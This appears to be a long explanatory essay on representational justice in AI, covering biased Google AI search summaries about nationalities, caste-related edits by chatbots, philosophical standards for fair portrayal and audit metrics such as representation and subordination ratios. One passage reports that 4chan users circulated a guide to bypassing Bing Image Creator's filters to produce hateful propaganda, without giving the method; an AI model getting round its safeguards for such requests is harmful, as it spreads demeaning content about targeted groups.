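# Representational justice and value-sensitive design in AI systems

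## Background: representational harm and value-sensitive design

When a language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) answers a question or makes up a story, it characterises nationalities, religions and castes, and it leaves some groups out. Debates about representational justice concern what the makers of such systems owe to the people described. Value-sensitive design is a method, dating from the 1990s, for finding out what the people affected by a technology value and building the technology accordingly. The practical question connecting the two subjects is whether designing a system this way helps groups that have so far had little say in it.

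A case from August 2026 illustrates the problem. The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout noticed that Google's AI summaries, which appear above search results, changed sharply with the nationality in the query. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) describes the video she posted. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the summary suggested enjoying the Italian charm and trusting her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she typed that she was alone with an Algerian, the second sentence gave the police's phone number. Accusations of racial bias "swept French media", according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). Saliou's newsroom, the technology site Next, then tried similar queries on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and portrayed *gitans*, a French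 word for Roma people, as dangerous by default.

The pattern was less consistent than the video suggested. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports a test by the Italian fact-checking outlet Facta, which ran the query in Italian for about 45 nationalities on 26 and 27 August. Five of them (Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian) produced the same alarmed message with an emergency number and an anti-violence helpline. For a German or a Norwegian, the summary recommended being open. Google had by then said that it had resolved the matter. "A Christian" and "a white person" also triggered the warning, while "a Muslim" and "a Black person" did not, and some users on X cited this to rebut the charge of racism. The rebuttal is weak, since a baseless alarm about Christians does not help Algerians, but the results do count against the simple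 explanation that the system ranks every group by Western prejudice. English-speaking users had also posted warnings about Indians and Chinese people that Facta could not reproduce in Italian. The newsroom tests therefore show that Google's product treated some nationalities as safe and others as dangerous, in certain languages on certain days, but not how often this happened or how it affected anyone.

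### Two kinds of harm

If the summary wronged the Algerian man in the query, it did so through what it implied about people like him. He took no part in the search and would probably never have learned of it. This is a representational harm, which a system does through the way it portrays, names or omits a social group. A system does allocative harm when it withholds resources or opportunities from a group, such as jobs or flats, and nobody in this episode lost either.

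The best-known example of an alleged allocative harm comes from the courts. In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) describe ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US judges and parole officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS systematically overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate whatever the defendant's ethnicity. The two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, but both were arguing about errors in decisions that affect a person's liberty.

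A single decision can cause representational harm without allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine a bank's algorithm that labels an applicant a credit risk but still finds a loan appropriate. The applicant gets the loan, so there is no allocative harm. There may be representational harm, particularly if the label is wrong and leads the applicant to think less of themselves. Each kind of harm can also contribute to the other. A model that associates Algerians with danger would keep somebody from getting a home if a landlord used it to screen tenants.

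Early work on computer bias focused mostly on allocation. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased system as one that unfairly denies some people an opportunity or assigns them an undesirable outcome. This definition fits COMPAS much better than it fits a search summary. In a 2017 conference paper, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that Crawford listed four representational harms that year: stereotyping, denigration, failure to recognise that a group exists, and under-representation. In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues used the distinction in a review of research on "bias" in language technology. They complained that many papers never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, and why, and the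 complaint still applies. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls "bias" too broad a term for a complete theory of how models behave, because the phenomena it covers have no single cause or remedy.

Researchers also disagree about where representational harm lies. Chien and Danks surveyed existing definitions and found that most pointed to observable behaviour, such as demeaning language or incitement to hatred. They argue that such behaviour is a symptom, and that the harm lies in changes to what people believe, feel or consider possible for themselves, as when a girl plays football worse because she believes that girls are worse at it. They add that negative associations are sometimes permissible. A model that links little schooling with poor credit, for example, may describe an economy accurately and help somebody design better policy.

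Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, make a similar distinction, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's separation of what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. In the Google case, the act is warning a woman against an Algerian, and the effects include her fear and, if he reads the warning, his humiliation. Corvi and colleagues classify the harm as an effect. If they are right, a researcher who counts offensive sentences is counting possible causes of harm without observing the harm itself.

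### Two senses of representation

"Representation" can mean portraying a group, as a model does, or speaking for a group where others make decisions, as a delegate does. The two meanings are easily confused.

One small audit found an output relevant to both representational harm and value-sensitive design. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), the tester asked three chatbots to polish professional texts by people who identified themselves as Dalit, a name that members of India's most oppressed castes have chosen as a political identity. One email began by introducing Rohan Kamble, "a Dalit researcher". Gemini's version kept his surname but deleted "Dalit", which removed that identity from his portrayal and overrode his own choice to state it. Claude deleted the word from one biography and used it in another, while Grok mostly kept it.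 The audit gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how common such deletions are.

A developer could fix how a model portrays Dalit people without giving them any more voice in its design, by adding a rule that the model must always keep the word "Dalit" without asking a single Dalit person. Some might well want the word left out of a job application. A company can also easily convene a panel of Dalit advisers and then ignore it, leaving the portrayal unchanged. An underrepresented group is any group with little presence in the training data, in the development teams or among the people whom developers consult, relative to its share of the people affected.

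The phrase "representational justice" has no settled definition in AI research. As *Justice After Identity* observes, every allegation of bias invokes some conception of justice, and authors often leave theirs unstated. A workable definition has to cover both portrayal and voice. Representational justice requires that AI systems portray groups in ways compatible with equal standing, and that those groups have a say in how they are portrayed. The emphasis on standing follows *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), which considers whether a depiction is just before considering whether it is accurate. That paper draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea that a just society lets all its members interact as peers.

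### How a language model acquires its portrayals

A model's portrayals build up over several stages of development, and different people make the decisions at each stage, so a model's portrayal of Algerians need not come from a rule written by an engineer at Google.

The developer first pretrains the model by running it over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusting it until it predicts well which word follows which. A model trained on many crime reports mentioning one nationality, and many travel pieces mentioning another, will continue sentences about them differently. It can also exaggerate patterns in its training text. If 60 per cent of the weddings in that text are Hindu, a model that favours the most likely continuation may write Hindu weddings nearly every time. Seth and colleagues found signs of this "winner-take-all" tendency in stories about Indian life by GPT-4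 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They also concluded that the model went beyond the imbalance in its training text, but this is an inference, because they compared the stories with census figures and did not measure the training text.

Before pretraining, developers remove duplicates, spam and abuse from the training text, and they often score documents for "quality", which somebody has to define. A filter that favors text resembling edited prose will discard more writing in dialect, and a blunt filter against slurs can remove pages where members of a group discuss the slurs aimed at them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) cites quality filters as one place where developers' own values enter a model unannounced.

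Preference training follows pretraining. It adjusts the model so that it produces the answers human raters prefer. In the classic procedure, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' preferences as a score. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. A common formula connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

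1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose that A contains the police number and B does not, and that 90 raters in 100 pick A because a safety warning looks prudent. The reward model fits these choices best when A scores about 2.2 points above B. Suppose also that the ten who picked B were the only raters of Algerian descent. The score does not record who they were or why they objected, and the language model learns to give the warning. Some developers now train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, or let another AI system do the ranking, but both methods still depend on somebody's judgement about what makes a good answer.

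The last influence on a model's output comes when the model is in use. The company that deploys it writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and a search product may add text from web pages. These instructions are easy to change, which makes them tempting for quick fixes, but changing them does not remove associations from earlier stages. Saliou attributes the result for Roma people to the prevalence of prejudice against them. This is plausible and would point to pretraining, but testers outside the company see only the finished text, so a newsroom cannot tell from its queries which stage produced the result.

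People outside the company could influence every stage of development and use, but at present they have little say in any of them: the choice of texts and their writers' consent, the definition of quality, the recruitment of raters and their guidelines, the tests before release, the wording of the system prompt, and the handling of complaints. Ziems and colleagues note that many people don't know their writing is in the training data. Raters supply the rankings that are treated as "human preferences", but a client or project manager often decides which values those rankings should reflect. Users can adjust some products to their taste. Indirect stakeholders, the people a system affects although they do not use it, are in the weakest position. They include a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model and the Algerian in the search query. In August 2026, public complaint got a response,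 but only with the help of a viral video.

### Value-sensitive design and the question of outcomes

The term "indirect stakeholder" comes from value-sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and others developed from the mid-1990s, as computers were spreading through workplaces and homes. Friedman's 1997 edited book, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, called on computer scientists to make attention to values part of their professional culture. VSD defines values broadly as what is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Its central claim is that technology is never neutral among values, because any design supports some of them more readily than others. VSD therefore holds that designers should consider values from the start, including those of indirect stakeholders as well as direct stakeholders, the people who use the system. The project's own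 account, *About VSD*, describes its approach as "principled and systematic" and commits to "progress (not perfection)". The method combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

All this advice is reasonable, but it can still fail. It matters to the groups concerned whether VSD and related methods change outcomes, and what each kind of study can show about that. "Outcome" has at least four meanings here, and people who claim success often switch from one to another.

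The design process is the level closest to the method. A method changes it if different people take part, or if the team notices a conflict it would have missed and decides differently. The next level is model output, where a change might mean that the police number disappears from the summary or the word "Dalit" stays in the email. The third is people's experience, meaning what readers believe and feel after reading the text, and what it is like to find their own group described in it. The furthest level is social standing, meaning whether landlords, employers, officials and strangers treat members of the group as equals.

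An improvement at one level does not necessarily lead to improvement at the next. A workshop can change how a team thinks without changing the model. Gemini's version of the Kamble email would pass a test for derogatory language, but the man who wrote the original might take the deletion as an insult. Studies also differ in the level they examine. Interviews with designers can document a process, and automated counts can compare the output of two models, but neither method involves readers. Experiments with readers can measure changes in belief over minutes or weeks. Social standing changes over years and for many reasons, so a researcher would have to compare otherwise similar communities exposed to different models to attribute any part of the change to a language model.

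## Philosophical arguments about what justice requires of model portrayals

A demand that AI systems portray groups justly means little without a standard for what counts as just. There are four main candidates. Accuracy requires a portrayal to match the facts, or the group's description of itself. Statistical parity requires a model to associate valued traits with every group equally often. Recognition rules out portrayals that lower a group's standing. Self-definition lets the group decide which portrayals are just. A model that called all nurses stupid would fail all four standards, so easy cases like this don't help us choose between them.

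Suppose that in some country men make up 65 per cent of doctors and 10 per cent of nurses. Users ask a model for 1,000 stories, each about one doctor and one nurse, without specifying anyone's gender. How many of the doctors should be women?

### Four standards applied to doctors and nurses

The argument for accuracy is that people form beliefs about the world from what a model writes, including its fiction, and that whoever runs a system people rely on should not mislead them. If a pattern that departs from the facts misleads readers, about 350 of the 1,000 doctors should be women and about 100 of the nurses should be men.

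A rule that portrayals must match real proportions applies only to a model's stories as a whole, which no user will read. No single story about a woman doctor can break it, because women doctors exist. The developer must also choose a reference population, because the facts don't determine which one to use. The share of women may be higher among young doctors than among all doctors, and a story may be set in another country or in 2050. If accuracy instead means fidelity to a group's description of itself, the developer needs surveys rather than staff records, and the two can differ. Records might show that nurses spend most of a shift on paperwork, while nurses describe their work as care.

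The argument for statistical parity begins with esteem. Some roles bring more of it than others, no gender is entitled to a larger share, and a model should therefore give valued roles to each gender at the same rate. In the notation of probability, this means

P(doctor | woman) = P(doctor | man),

so that a woman in the stories is as likely to be the doctor as a man is. The accurate collection fails badly. It contains 1,250 women, of whom 28 per cent are doctors, and 750 men, of whom 87 per cent are. A collection in which women fill half of each role passes. So does one with only 200 women doctors and 200 women nurses, in which men fill the other 1,600 roles, so a developer who cares about women's presence needs a second rule. A model that insulted men and women equally often would pass as well. Parity also covers only the traits that somebody thought to count. As Xiang (2024), in *Fairness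 & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, points out, a developer can balance a set of pictures by gender and still find that most of the people doing laundry are women.

Defenders of recognition care about how the proportions affect people. They hold that a just society lets its members deal with one another as equals, that portrayals repeated across a widely used system can mark some people as lesser, and that developers should not contribute to this. On this view, the number of women doctors matters only for its effect on people's standing. Although accurate, 350 may be too few if a long run of male doctors helps to keep women in subordinate posts, but it is acceptable if the run makes no difference to anybody's standing.

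The argument for self-definition is that a group should have the authority to decide how a model portrays it, because people generally have a better claim than strangers to say who they are, and outsiders have often described groups in ways that suited themselves. In the hospital stories, it is hard to say which group should decide. Women doctors may want more women in the role. Nurses may resent the assumption that a writer honours a woman by making her a doctor, and male nurses may ask to appear more often. Women as a whole include doctors, nurses and many who are neither, and they have no body that could decide for them.

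### The case for recognition over accuracy

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Severin Engelmann and Daniel Susser argue for recognition, starting from Nancy Fraser's parity of participation, the principle that social arrangements must "permit all (adult) members of society to interact with one another as peers". Parity has a material condition, that people have enough resources to take part, and a cultural one, that no institutionalised norm systematically depreciates a category of people. Fraser illustrates the difference with a Black Wall Street banker who has plenty of money but lacks equal standing and cannot get a taxi.

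Fraser uses tests at two levels to decide whether a claim for recognition is justified. Between groups, the claimants must show that prevailing cultural values deny them equal participation, as when a marriage law excludes same-sex couples. Within the group, they must show that the recognition they seek would not subordinate some of their own members. A religious minority would fail this test if it sought recognition for practices that lower women's standing. The remedy also must not subordinate people outside the group, which rules out white supremacists' complaint that living beside other races damages their self-esteem.

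In the hospital case, women would have to show that repeatedly portraying doctors as men is part of a pattern that keeps women from participating as equals. A traditionalist nursing association might ask the developer to portray every nurse as a woman, in honour of the profession's history. That request would fail because it would exclude male nurses and tie women more closely to the lower-paid job.

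Engelmann and Susser accept that an inaccurate portrayal may point to an injustice, but they give three reasons for not making accuracy the goal.

One argument is that accurate portrayals can entrench a hierarchy. Safiya Noble found that commercial image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women, which roughly matched the US workforce at the time. Engelmann and Susser think such results arguably reinforced women's lower status, so there is a case for showing a higher proportion of women among doctors than the workforce has. They add that there are reasonable arguments against doing so, and that reliability and trust might suffer.

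They also doubt that anyone has clear authority to say whether a portrayal of a group is accurate. Consulting the group helps, but the company usually chooses the participants, sets the limits of the discussion and decides whether their answers change the model.

Critics also object that groups have no fixed boundaries. People migrate, marry out and belong to several groups at once, and members disagree about what their culture is. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib describes a culture as a conversation between generations, not a container of beliefs. Recording a single set of values for a group therefore favours some members' views over others'. Preference training can hide these disagreements altogether, since it usually combines the ratings of even a varied panel into a single reward score. Developers could weight the raters, divide them into subgroups or train several models, but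 each choice also favours some account of the group over others.

The objection about hierarchy is the strongest one against accuracy as an ideal, but it depends on the empirical premise that accurate pictures of male doctors lower women's standing. Engelmann and Susser argue for this premise without measuring the effect. Their other two objections are also problems for recognition, because somebody has to judge whether a portrayal lowers a group's standing, and that requires some idea of who belongs to the group. Fraser's view of what recognition protects partly answers the problem of group boundaries.

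### What recognition protects: Honneth, Fraser and Young

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Recognition* distinguishes respect, which everyone deserves as an autonomous person, from esteem for particular achievements or ways of life. A model would deny nurses respect if it described them as less than human, and esteem if it portrayed nursing as a failed attempt at medicine.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that recognition matters because people depend on it psychologically. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (1995), he adopts Hegel's premise that nobody forms a practical identity without recognition from others. Loving relationships give people self-confidence, legal rights give them self-respect, and social appreciation of their accomplishments gives them self-esteem. In a 2004 article, Honneth argued that a theory of justice should start from avoiding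 humiliation and disrespect, and he criticised Fraser for treating recognition and redistribution as separate.

In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), Fraser accepts that racism and sexism injure people's self-image, but she distrusts the psychological approach because it makes repairing identity the aim of politics. A movement that demands respect for its "authentic" culture pressures its members to conform and hides the struggle over who may speak for them. Under her alternative, the status model, recognition is owed to individual members as full partners in social life, not to a group identity. This partly answers the question about boundaries, because one can ask whether women work as surgeons on equal terms without settling what all women have in common. Her argument also counts against self-definition as a complete standard, since under that standard no one outside a group could challenge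 an account of it.

The two theories differ on the Algerian man in the Google search. If he never learns of the warning, it cannot humiliate him or change how he sees himself, so a theory that starts from experienced disrespect hardly applies to his case. On Fraser's account, the warning may still wrong him if it helps to lower the standing of Algerians.

But Fraser counts a demeaning value as misrecognition only when institutions regulate how people interact according to it, as in marriage laws, welfare policies and racial profiling by the police. Being "thought ill of, looked down upon or devalued" in other people's beliefs or representations is not enough. A chatbot's story about a male doctor does not obviously meet this standard. Engelmann and Susser say that model outputs can create or sustain patterns of cultural value, which leaves open when such a pattern becomes institutional. The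 link to an institution is more direct if a hospital uses the model to write its training materials. Fraser also allows for informal institutions such as long-standing customs, and the default answers of a very widely used product might come to work like one. Anyone who accuses a developer of misrecognition in her sense still has to connect the model's outputs to an institution that regulates how people interact.

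Her model permits several remedies, because people need different things to take part as peers. Some need others to stop exaggerating a difference, so the developer could stop the system from remarking that a surgeon is a woman. Others need people to notice a difference that has been ignored, which might mean generating stories about shifts that only suit doctors with a wife at home. A remedy can also show that the dominant group is one group among others, for example by having the system write "male doctor" as often as "female doctor". The most radical option would be to question the ranking of doctors above nurses.

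The American political theorist Iris Marion Young would probably have begun with that ranking. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014), first published around 1990, she argues that many typically feminine jobs spend women's energy on enhancing the status or comfort of others, usually men, and that the work of nurses and other carers often goes unnoticed and underpaid. She also describes a divide between professionals, whom others are prepared to listen to, and workers who mostly take orders. Another form of oppression she lists is cultural imperialism, which the online reference work Philopedia explains as treating the dominant group's experience as universal, leaving other groups invisible, stereotyped or devalued. A model could write 500 women doctors and still preserve the divide between professionals and other workers if it portrayed every nurse as someone who only takes orders.

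### Why portrayal leads to voice

In 2000, Fraser mentioned political obstacles to equal participation only in a footnote. *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (Fraser 2005) treats them as a third dimension of justice, alongside distribution and recognition. She calls this dimension representation, meaning political voice. It covers membership, which determines who may make claims, and decision rules, which determine how people argue about claims and settle them. She calls injustice in either "misrepresentation", which is confusing here because writers on AI use the word for inaccurate portrayal.

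Unfair decision rules give some members less than an equal say. Fraser regards a wrongly drawn boundary as a deeper injustice, which she calls misframing, because it excludes people from the argument altogether. Suppose Google consulted its French users about the search summaries and gave each an equal vote. Algerians in Algeria would have no say, although the summaries describe them. Fraser's most promising remedy is the all-affected principle, under which everybody affected by a structure or institution has moral standing in relation to it. This includes the people whom value-sensitive design calls indirect stakeholders. Her slogan, "No redistribution or recognition without representation", expresses the link between portrayal and voice. But she was writing about states and the global economy, and the principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because such a model portrays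 nearly everybody.

If developers consult people about a model's portrayals only to improve the product, they lose that reason once another method works better, such as leaving corrections to experts, who might be faster. Wielinga and Buijsman address this kind of objection in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) with a reason that does not depend on results. They draw on Young's view that a good life includes expressing one's experience and helping to determine the conditions of one's own action. A company that shapes those conditions without giving people a say dominates them, even if it means well.

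Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups judged an algorithm's division of goods fairer once they could discuss and change it, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. They concede that participants may have judged the division fairer only because they discovered it was already the best available. This doubt does not undermine the argument from domination, but that argument works better for fraud detection or gig work, where an algorithm directly governs what people can do, than for a story about a nurse.

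### Injustice to people as knowers

A person's standing includes being treated as someone who knows things. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 for wrongs against people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credibility. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, give the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water until academic investigators found alarming levels of lead. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it, as has often happened to transgender people.

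Kay and colleagues identify four ways in which generative AI can cause such injustice or help people commit it. A model can amplify prejudices from its training data, and users can deliberately make it fabricate material that discredits a group. A model can also lack the cultural understanding to portray an experience, or give some groups poorer access to knowledge than others. Amplification works partly because people wrongly trust the model over those its output discredits.

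Kay and colleagues take their examples from 2023 models, so the examples illustrate kinds of wrong but are weak evidence about current systems. When the news-rating company NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 to write 100 known falsehoods, it complied with 80 of the requests, including one for propaganda denying the abuses in China's Uyghur internment camps. They acknowledge that this was a simulation. The testers asked for falsehoods, so the result does not show what the model would have written unprompted. The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same beaming smile, which a blogger recognised from modern American group photos. GPT-3.5 also reported fewer deaths from the same airstrikes in Turkish than in the Kurdish language Kurmanji, and fewer in Hebrew than in Arabic.

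The idea covers something that counting doctors by gender would not reveal. Suppose that in most of the 1,000 stories the nurse notices a problem, the doctor dismisses it, and the doctor turns out to be right. Even if the genders were perfectly balanced, readers would learn to discount what nurses say.

Epistemic injustice is also a reason to give accuracy more importance than Engelmann and Susser do. A text that denies the abuse of Uyghurs wrongs the witnesses because their testimony is true. Kay and colleagues count a statement as true if adequate evidence verifies it or if the relevant social groups have reached a robust consensus about it. Evidence can settle whether the camps exist, but appealing to consensus brings back the dispute about authority, since somebody has to decide which groups are relevant.

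### Objections

Many people think that a model should be truthful and neutral, and should leave questions of justice to its users. If a developer raises the number of women doctors above 350 because of its views on gender, readers get a false picture that they did not request and probably cannot detect. They may also conclude that medicine no longer has a problem, and the correction would then hide the inequality that prompted it. This worry became familiar in 2024, when Google's image generator drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and a 2025 US executive order turned a version of it into policy for models that the federal government buys.

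Uncorrected models are often not neutral, contrary to the objection's assumption. Xiang reports a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up 3 per cent of the judges in generated images, against 34 per cent of US judges. That is a representation ratio of about 0.09, where 1 would mean that women appeared as often as they do on the bench. People who want accuracy and people who think the shortage of women lowers women's standing should both support raising the figure to 34 per cent, and could disagree only about raising it further. In *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined 180 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that the default person was white, able-bodied and masculine in appearance. They chose their prompts to bring out contrasts of privilege, so the pictures are not a random sample of what users see.

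Developers can also have a model treat requests for facts differently from requests for fiction. A model asked what share of doctors are women should answer 35 per cent, whereas a story about one doctor is not a claim about that share. This distinction answers the neutrality objection for statistics and most fiction, but not for textbook illustrations, historical scenes or pictures of "a typical doctor", which readers may take as information. Engelmann and Susser ask when an idealised portrayal becomes a counter-productive distortion, but they offer no general answer. It is also unclear what a developer owes to users who reject Fraser's conception of justice.

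Engineers have a different complaint, that recognition gives them nothing to compute. Fraser agrees that parity of participation "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method". She, Engelmann and Susser would have the public debate it instead. Courts apply ideas such as reasonable care without a formula, and Fraser's tests do exclude some options. But this objection also stands, because a court can spend months on one case, while a model answers immediately. Users get some default while the public is still debating, and the theory does not settle who should choose that default or when the debate has gone on long enough.

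Some critics argue that any standard for groups essentialises them by treating their members as if they shared a nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related worry, that people who need recognition depend on their society's dominant norms and so end up conforming to them. Young answers that groups are real but have no essence. They form and fade, and they cut across one another, so Black Americans, for example, differ by class, gender, region and much else. Together with Fraser's focus on individual standing, this answer defends the theory well but helps less with measurement. A philosopher can leave a group's boundaries vague, but an engineer counting the women in 1,000 stories has to put every character in some category, including those who are non-binary and those whose gender the story never reveals.

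A further objection is that a few companies could restrict free expression by enforcing one idea of dignity on all writers. A novelist may need a sexist surgeon, and a satirist may need a crude stereotype. The obvious reply is that the four standards apply mainly to defaults. None of the 1,000 users mentioned gender, and a user who asks for a male doctor should get one. In the United States, the standards are also chiefly moral demands on companies rather than state censorship, because, according to Xiang, anti-discrimination law there offers no direct protection against representational harm.

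That reply fails for requests meant to demean. Kay and colleagues recount how users of the message board 4chan circulated a guide to bypassing the filters on Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which investigators at Bellingcat then followed to obtain antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist propaganda. A developer has good reason to refuse such requests. But the same picture could appear in a satire or a history lesson, and none of the four standards provides a way to distinguish these uses from demeaning ones based on the text of a request.

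### What a developer would have to do

The standards call for different work before the model writes anything, and for different defaults when it does.

| Standard | What the developer needs | Default for the 1,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Workforce figures for a stated place and time, or surveys of the group | About 350 women doctors and 100 male nurses |
| Statistical parity | A list of valued roles and traits, with counts for each group | Women and men equally likely to be the doctor, for example 500 women in each role |
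| Recognition | Evidence of effects on people's standing, and public debate about it | No fixed number, and attention to how the nurses appear |
| Self-definition | A fair way for the group to decide, and a commitment to follow the decision | Whatever the group chooses |

Accuracy and parity conflict. With one doctor and one nurse in each story, parity requires as many women doctors as women nurses, while accuracy requires 350 women doctors and 900 women nurses. Engineering cannot satisfy both standards until the two professions employ the same proportion of women.

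Recognition and self-definition conflict when a group asks for a portrayal that would subordinate some of its members, as in the case of the nursing association. The developer must then either overrule the people it consulted or accept a portrayal it considers unjust. A group and its members can also conflict over self-definition, for example if a Dalit organisation and a Dalit job applicant disagree about keeping the word "Dalit". In a letter about one person, that person's wishes should normally prevail, but when a model is asked to describe Dalit people in general, there is no single person whose wishes could decide the description.

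Leaving the doctor's gender unstated does not always avoid the choice. In English it works until the story needs a pronoun, and even "they" may sound evasive after a few pages. In French, a nurse is an *infirmier* (male) or an *infirmière* (female) from the first mention. Readers may also picture a man when the text says only "the doctor."

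## Measurements of how language models portray social groups

Developers who want to follow any of these standards first need to know how their model currently portrays people. Researchers investigate this with audits, in which they send a model many prompts and analyse what it writes. They cannot observe erasure directly in a text, so their findings depend heavily on what they decide to count.

### From a disputed concept to a measurement

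Measurement theory, which comes from the social sciences, separates two steps that are easy to confuse. Researchers first narrow the many things people mean by a word such as "erasure" to one explicit definition. They then build an instrument to measure it, such as a word list or instructions for annotators. Critics can challenge the definition and the instrument separately.

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, counts a bias as harmful to the extent that a model's output depends on information it ought not to use, such as gender. As printed, his formula for this harm contradicts the definition. It compares the model's output probabilities with and without that information, but then takes the inverse of the difference, so a model that ignores gender completely gets an infinite score. Removing the inverse makes the formula match his definition.

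Corvi and colleagues treat harms as effects of speech acts, and define a representational harm as one that occurs when an output further entrenches a social hierarchy. Their taxonomy covers the acts that have this effect. Stereotyping means presenting the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and treating a trait as a sign of genuine membership, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". Demeaning also means setting a group apart, and lowering it, but without making the trait a test of membership, as in "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". Erasing means ignoring differences that matter socially, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists. The full taxonomy lists more than 30 patterns, including some compliments. Praising a group as brave in the face of adversity, for example, counts as demeaning because it reduces people to one flattering trait.

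Under Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy, Google's advice about being alone with an Algerian would count as demeaning, since it fits the pattern of stigmatising a group as dangerous. It wouldn't count as stereotyping, because it doesn't treat being dangerous as part of what makes someone a real Algerian. But somebody who saw only that summary would find a phone number and a sensible precaution. The problem becomes visible in comparison with the Italian version, and the taxonomy was designed for particular behaviours, not for differences across many outputs.

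Erasure is harder to identify because the evidence is that something is missing. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel et al., 2026) defines it as the de-emphasis of a target, compared with an alternative text that does less to reproduce an undesirable social pattern. A researcher who alleges erasure has to specify six components. The paper's worked example is a news summary that ends "He then died in an officer-involved shooting". The last column of the table applies the same components to Gemini's edit of the email by Rohan Kamble, the Dalit researcher in the caste audit.

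| Component | News summary | Edited email |
|---|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | The officers' role in the death | Kamble's Dalit identity |
| Object of analysis: the text under examination | The summary | Gemini's version |
| Base knowledge: what the text should reflect | The full article | Kamble's draft |
| Background conditions: the pattern to avoid | Media reports that play down police violence | Pressure on Dalit people to conceal their caste |
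| Alternative: a better text | "Police officers shot and killed him" | A polished email that keeps "a Dalit researcher" |
| De-emphasis: how the texts differ | Wording that hides who fired | Deletion of one word |

Corvi and colleagues would probably also classify the news summary as erasing, under a pattern they describe as diffusing accountability for a harm. The two definitions differ when the target is not a social group, because Liu and colleagues allow for the erasure of a language, a topic or a history.

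The most useful component is the alternative, because it requires researchers to state what the model should have written. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that the papers rarely stated this. Most of them looked for patterns across many outputs. The Kamble email shows that one output can be enough when the model is editing a text, because anyone can compare the edit with the draft. When a model invents a story, there is no draft to compare, so researchers usually have to count patterns across many outputs.

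### Counting characters and their roles

The representation ratio divides a group's share of the characters in a model's output by its share of a reference population. Suppose that a group makes up 6 per cent of a country's people and 1.2 per cent of the characters in a model's stories. Its ratio is

1.2% / 6% = 0.2.

In 1,000 characters, the group appears 12 times, whereas its share of the population would give 60.

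A developer could raise this ratio to 1 and still portray the group badly. For example, 1,000 stories might each have one doctor and one patient, with 120 of the 2,000 characters belonging to the group. That is 6 per cent, a ratio of exactly 1. If 12 of them are doctors and 108 are patients, the group supplies 1.2 per cent of the doctors and 10.8 per cent of the patients. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) measure this imbalance with a subordination ratio, which divides a group's share of the subordinate roles by its share of the dominant ones. The subordination ratio here is 10.8 / 1.2 = 9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the group was equally common in both roles.

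The subordination ratio, even when it is 1, does not measure how the model describes the doctors. *Marked Personas* (2023) compares a model's descriptions of a group, such as Black women, with its descriptions of people whom a culture treats as the default, and identifies the words that distinguish the two sets. A full audit needs all three measures, because a model can pass any one of them and fail the others.

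Shieh and colleagues applied the two ratios to 500,000 short texts collected between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their prompts covered school, work and personal relationships in the United States and did not specify the characters' race, gender or sexuality. Half of the prompts involved no difference in power, and the other half paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need".

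The team inferred gender from pronouns and titles. They inferred race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records in which 27 million people state their own race. They counted race fractionally, so each character named Sarah added 0.749 to the count of white characters, because the name had a 74.9 per cent likelihood of belonging to a white person.

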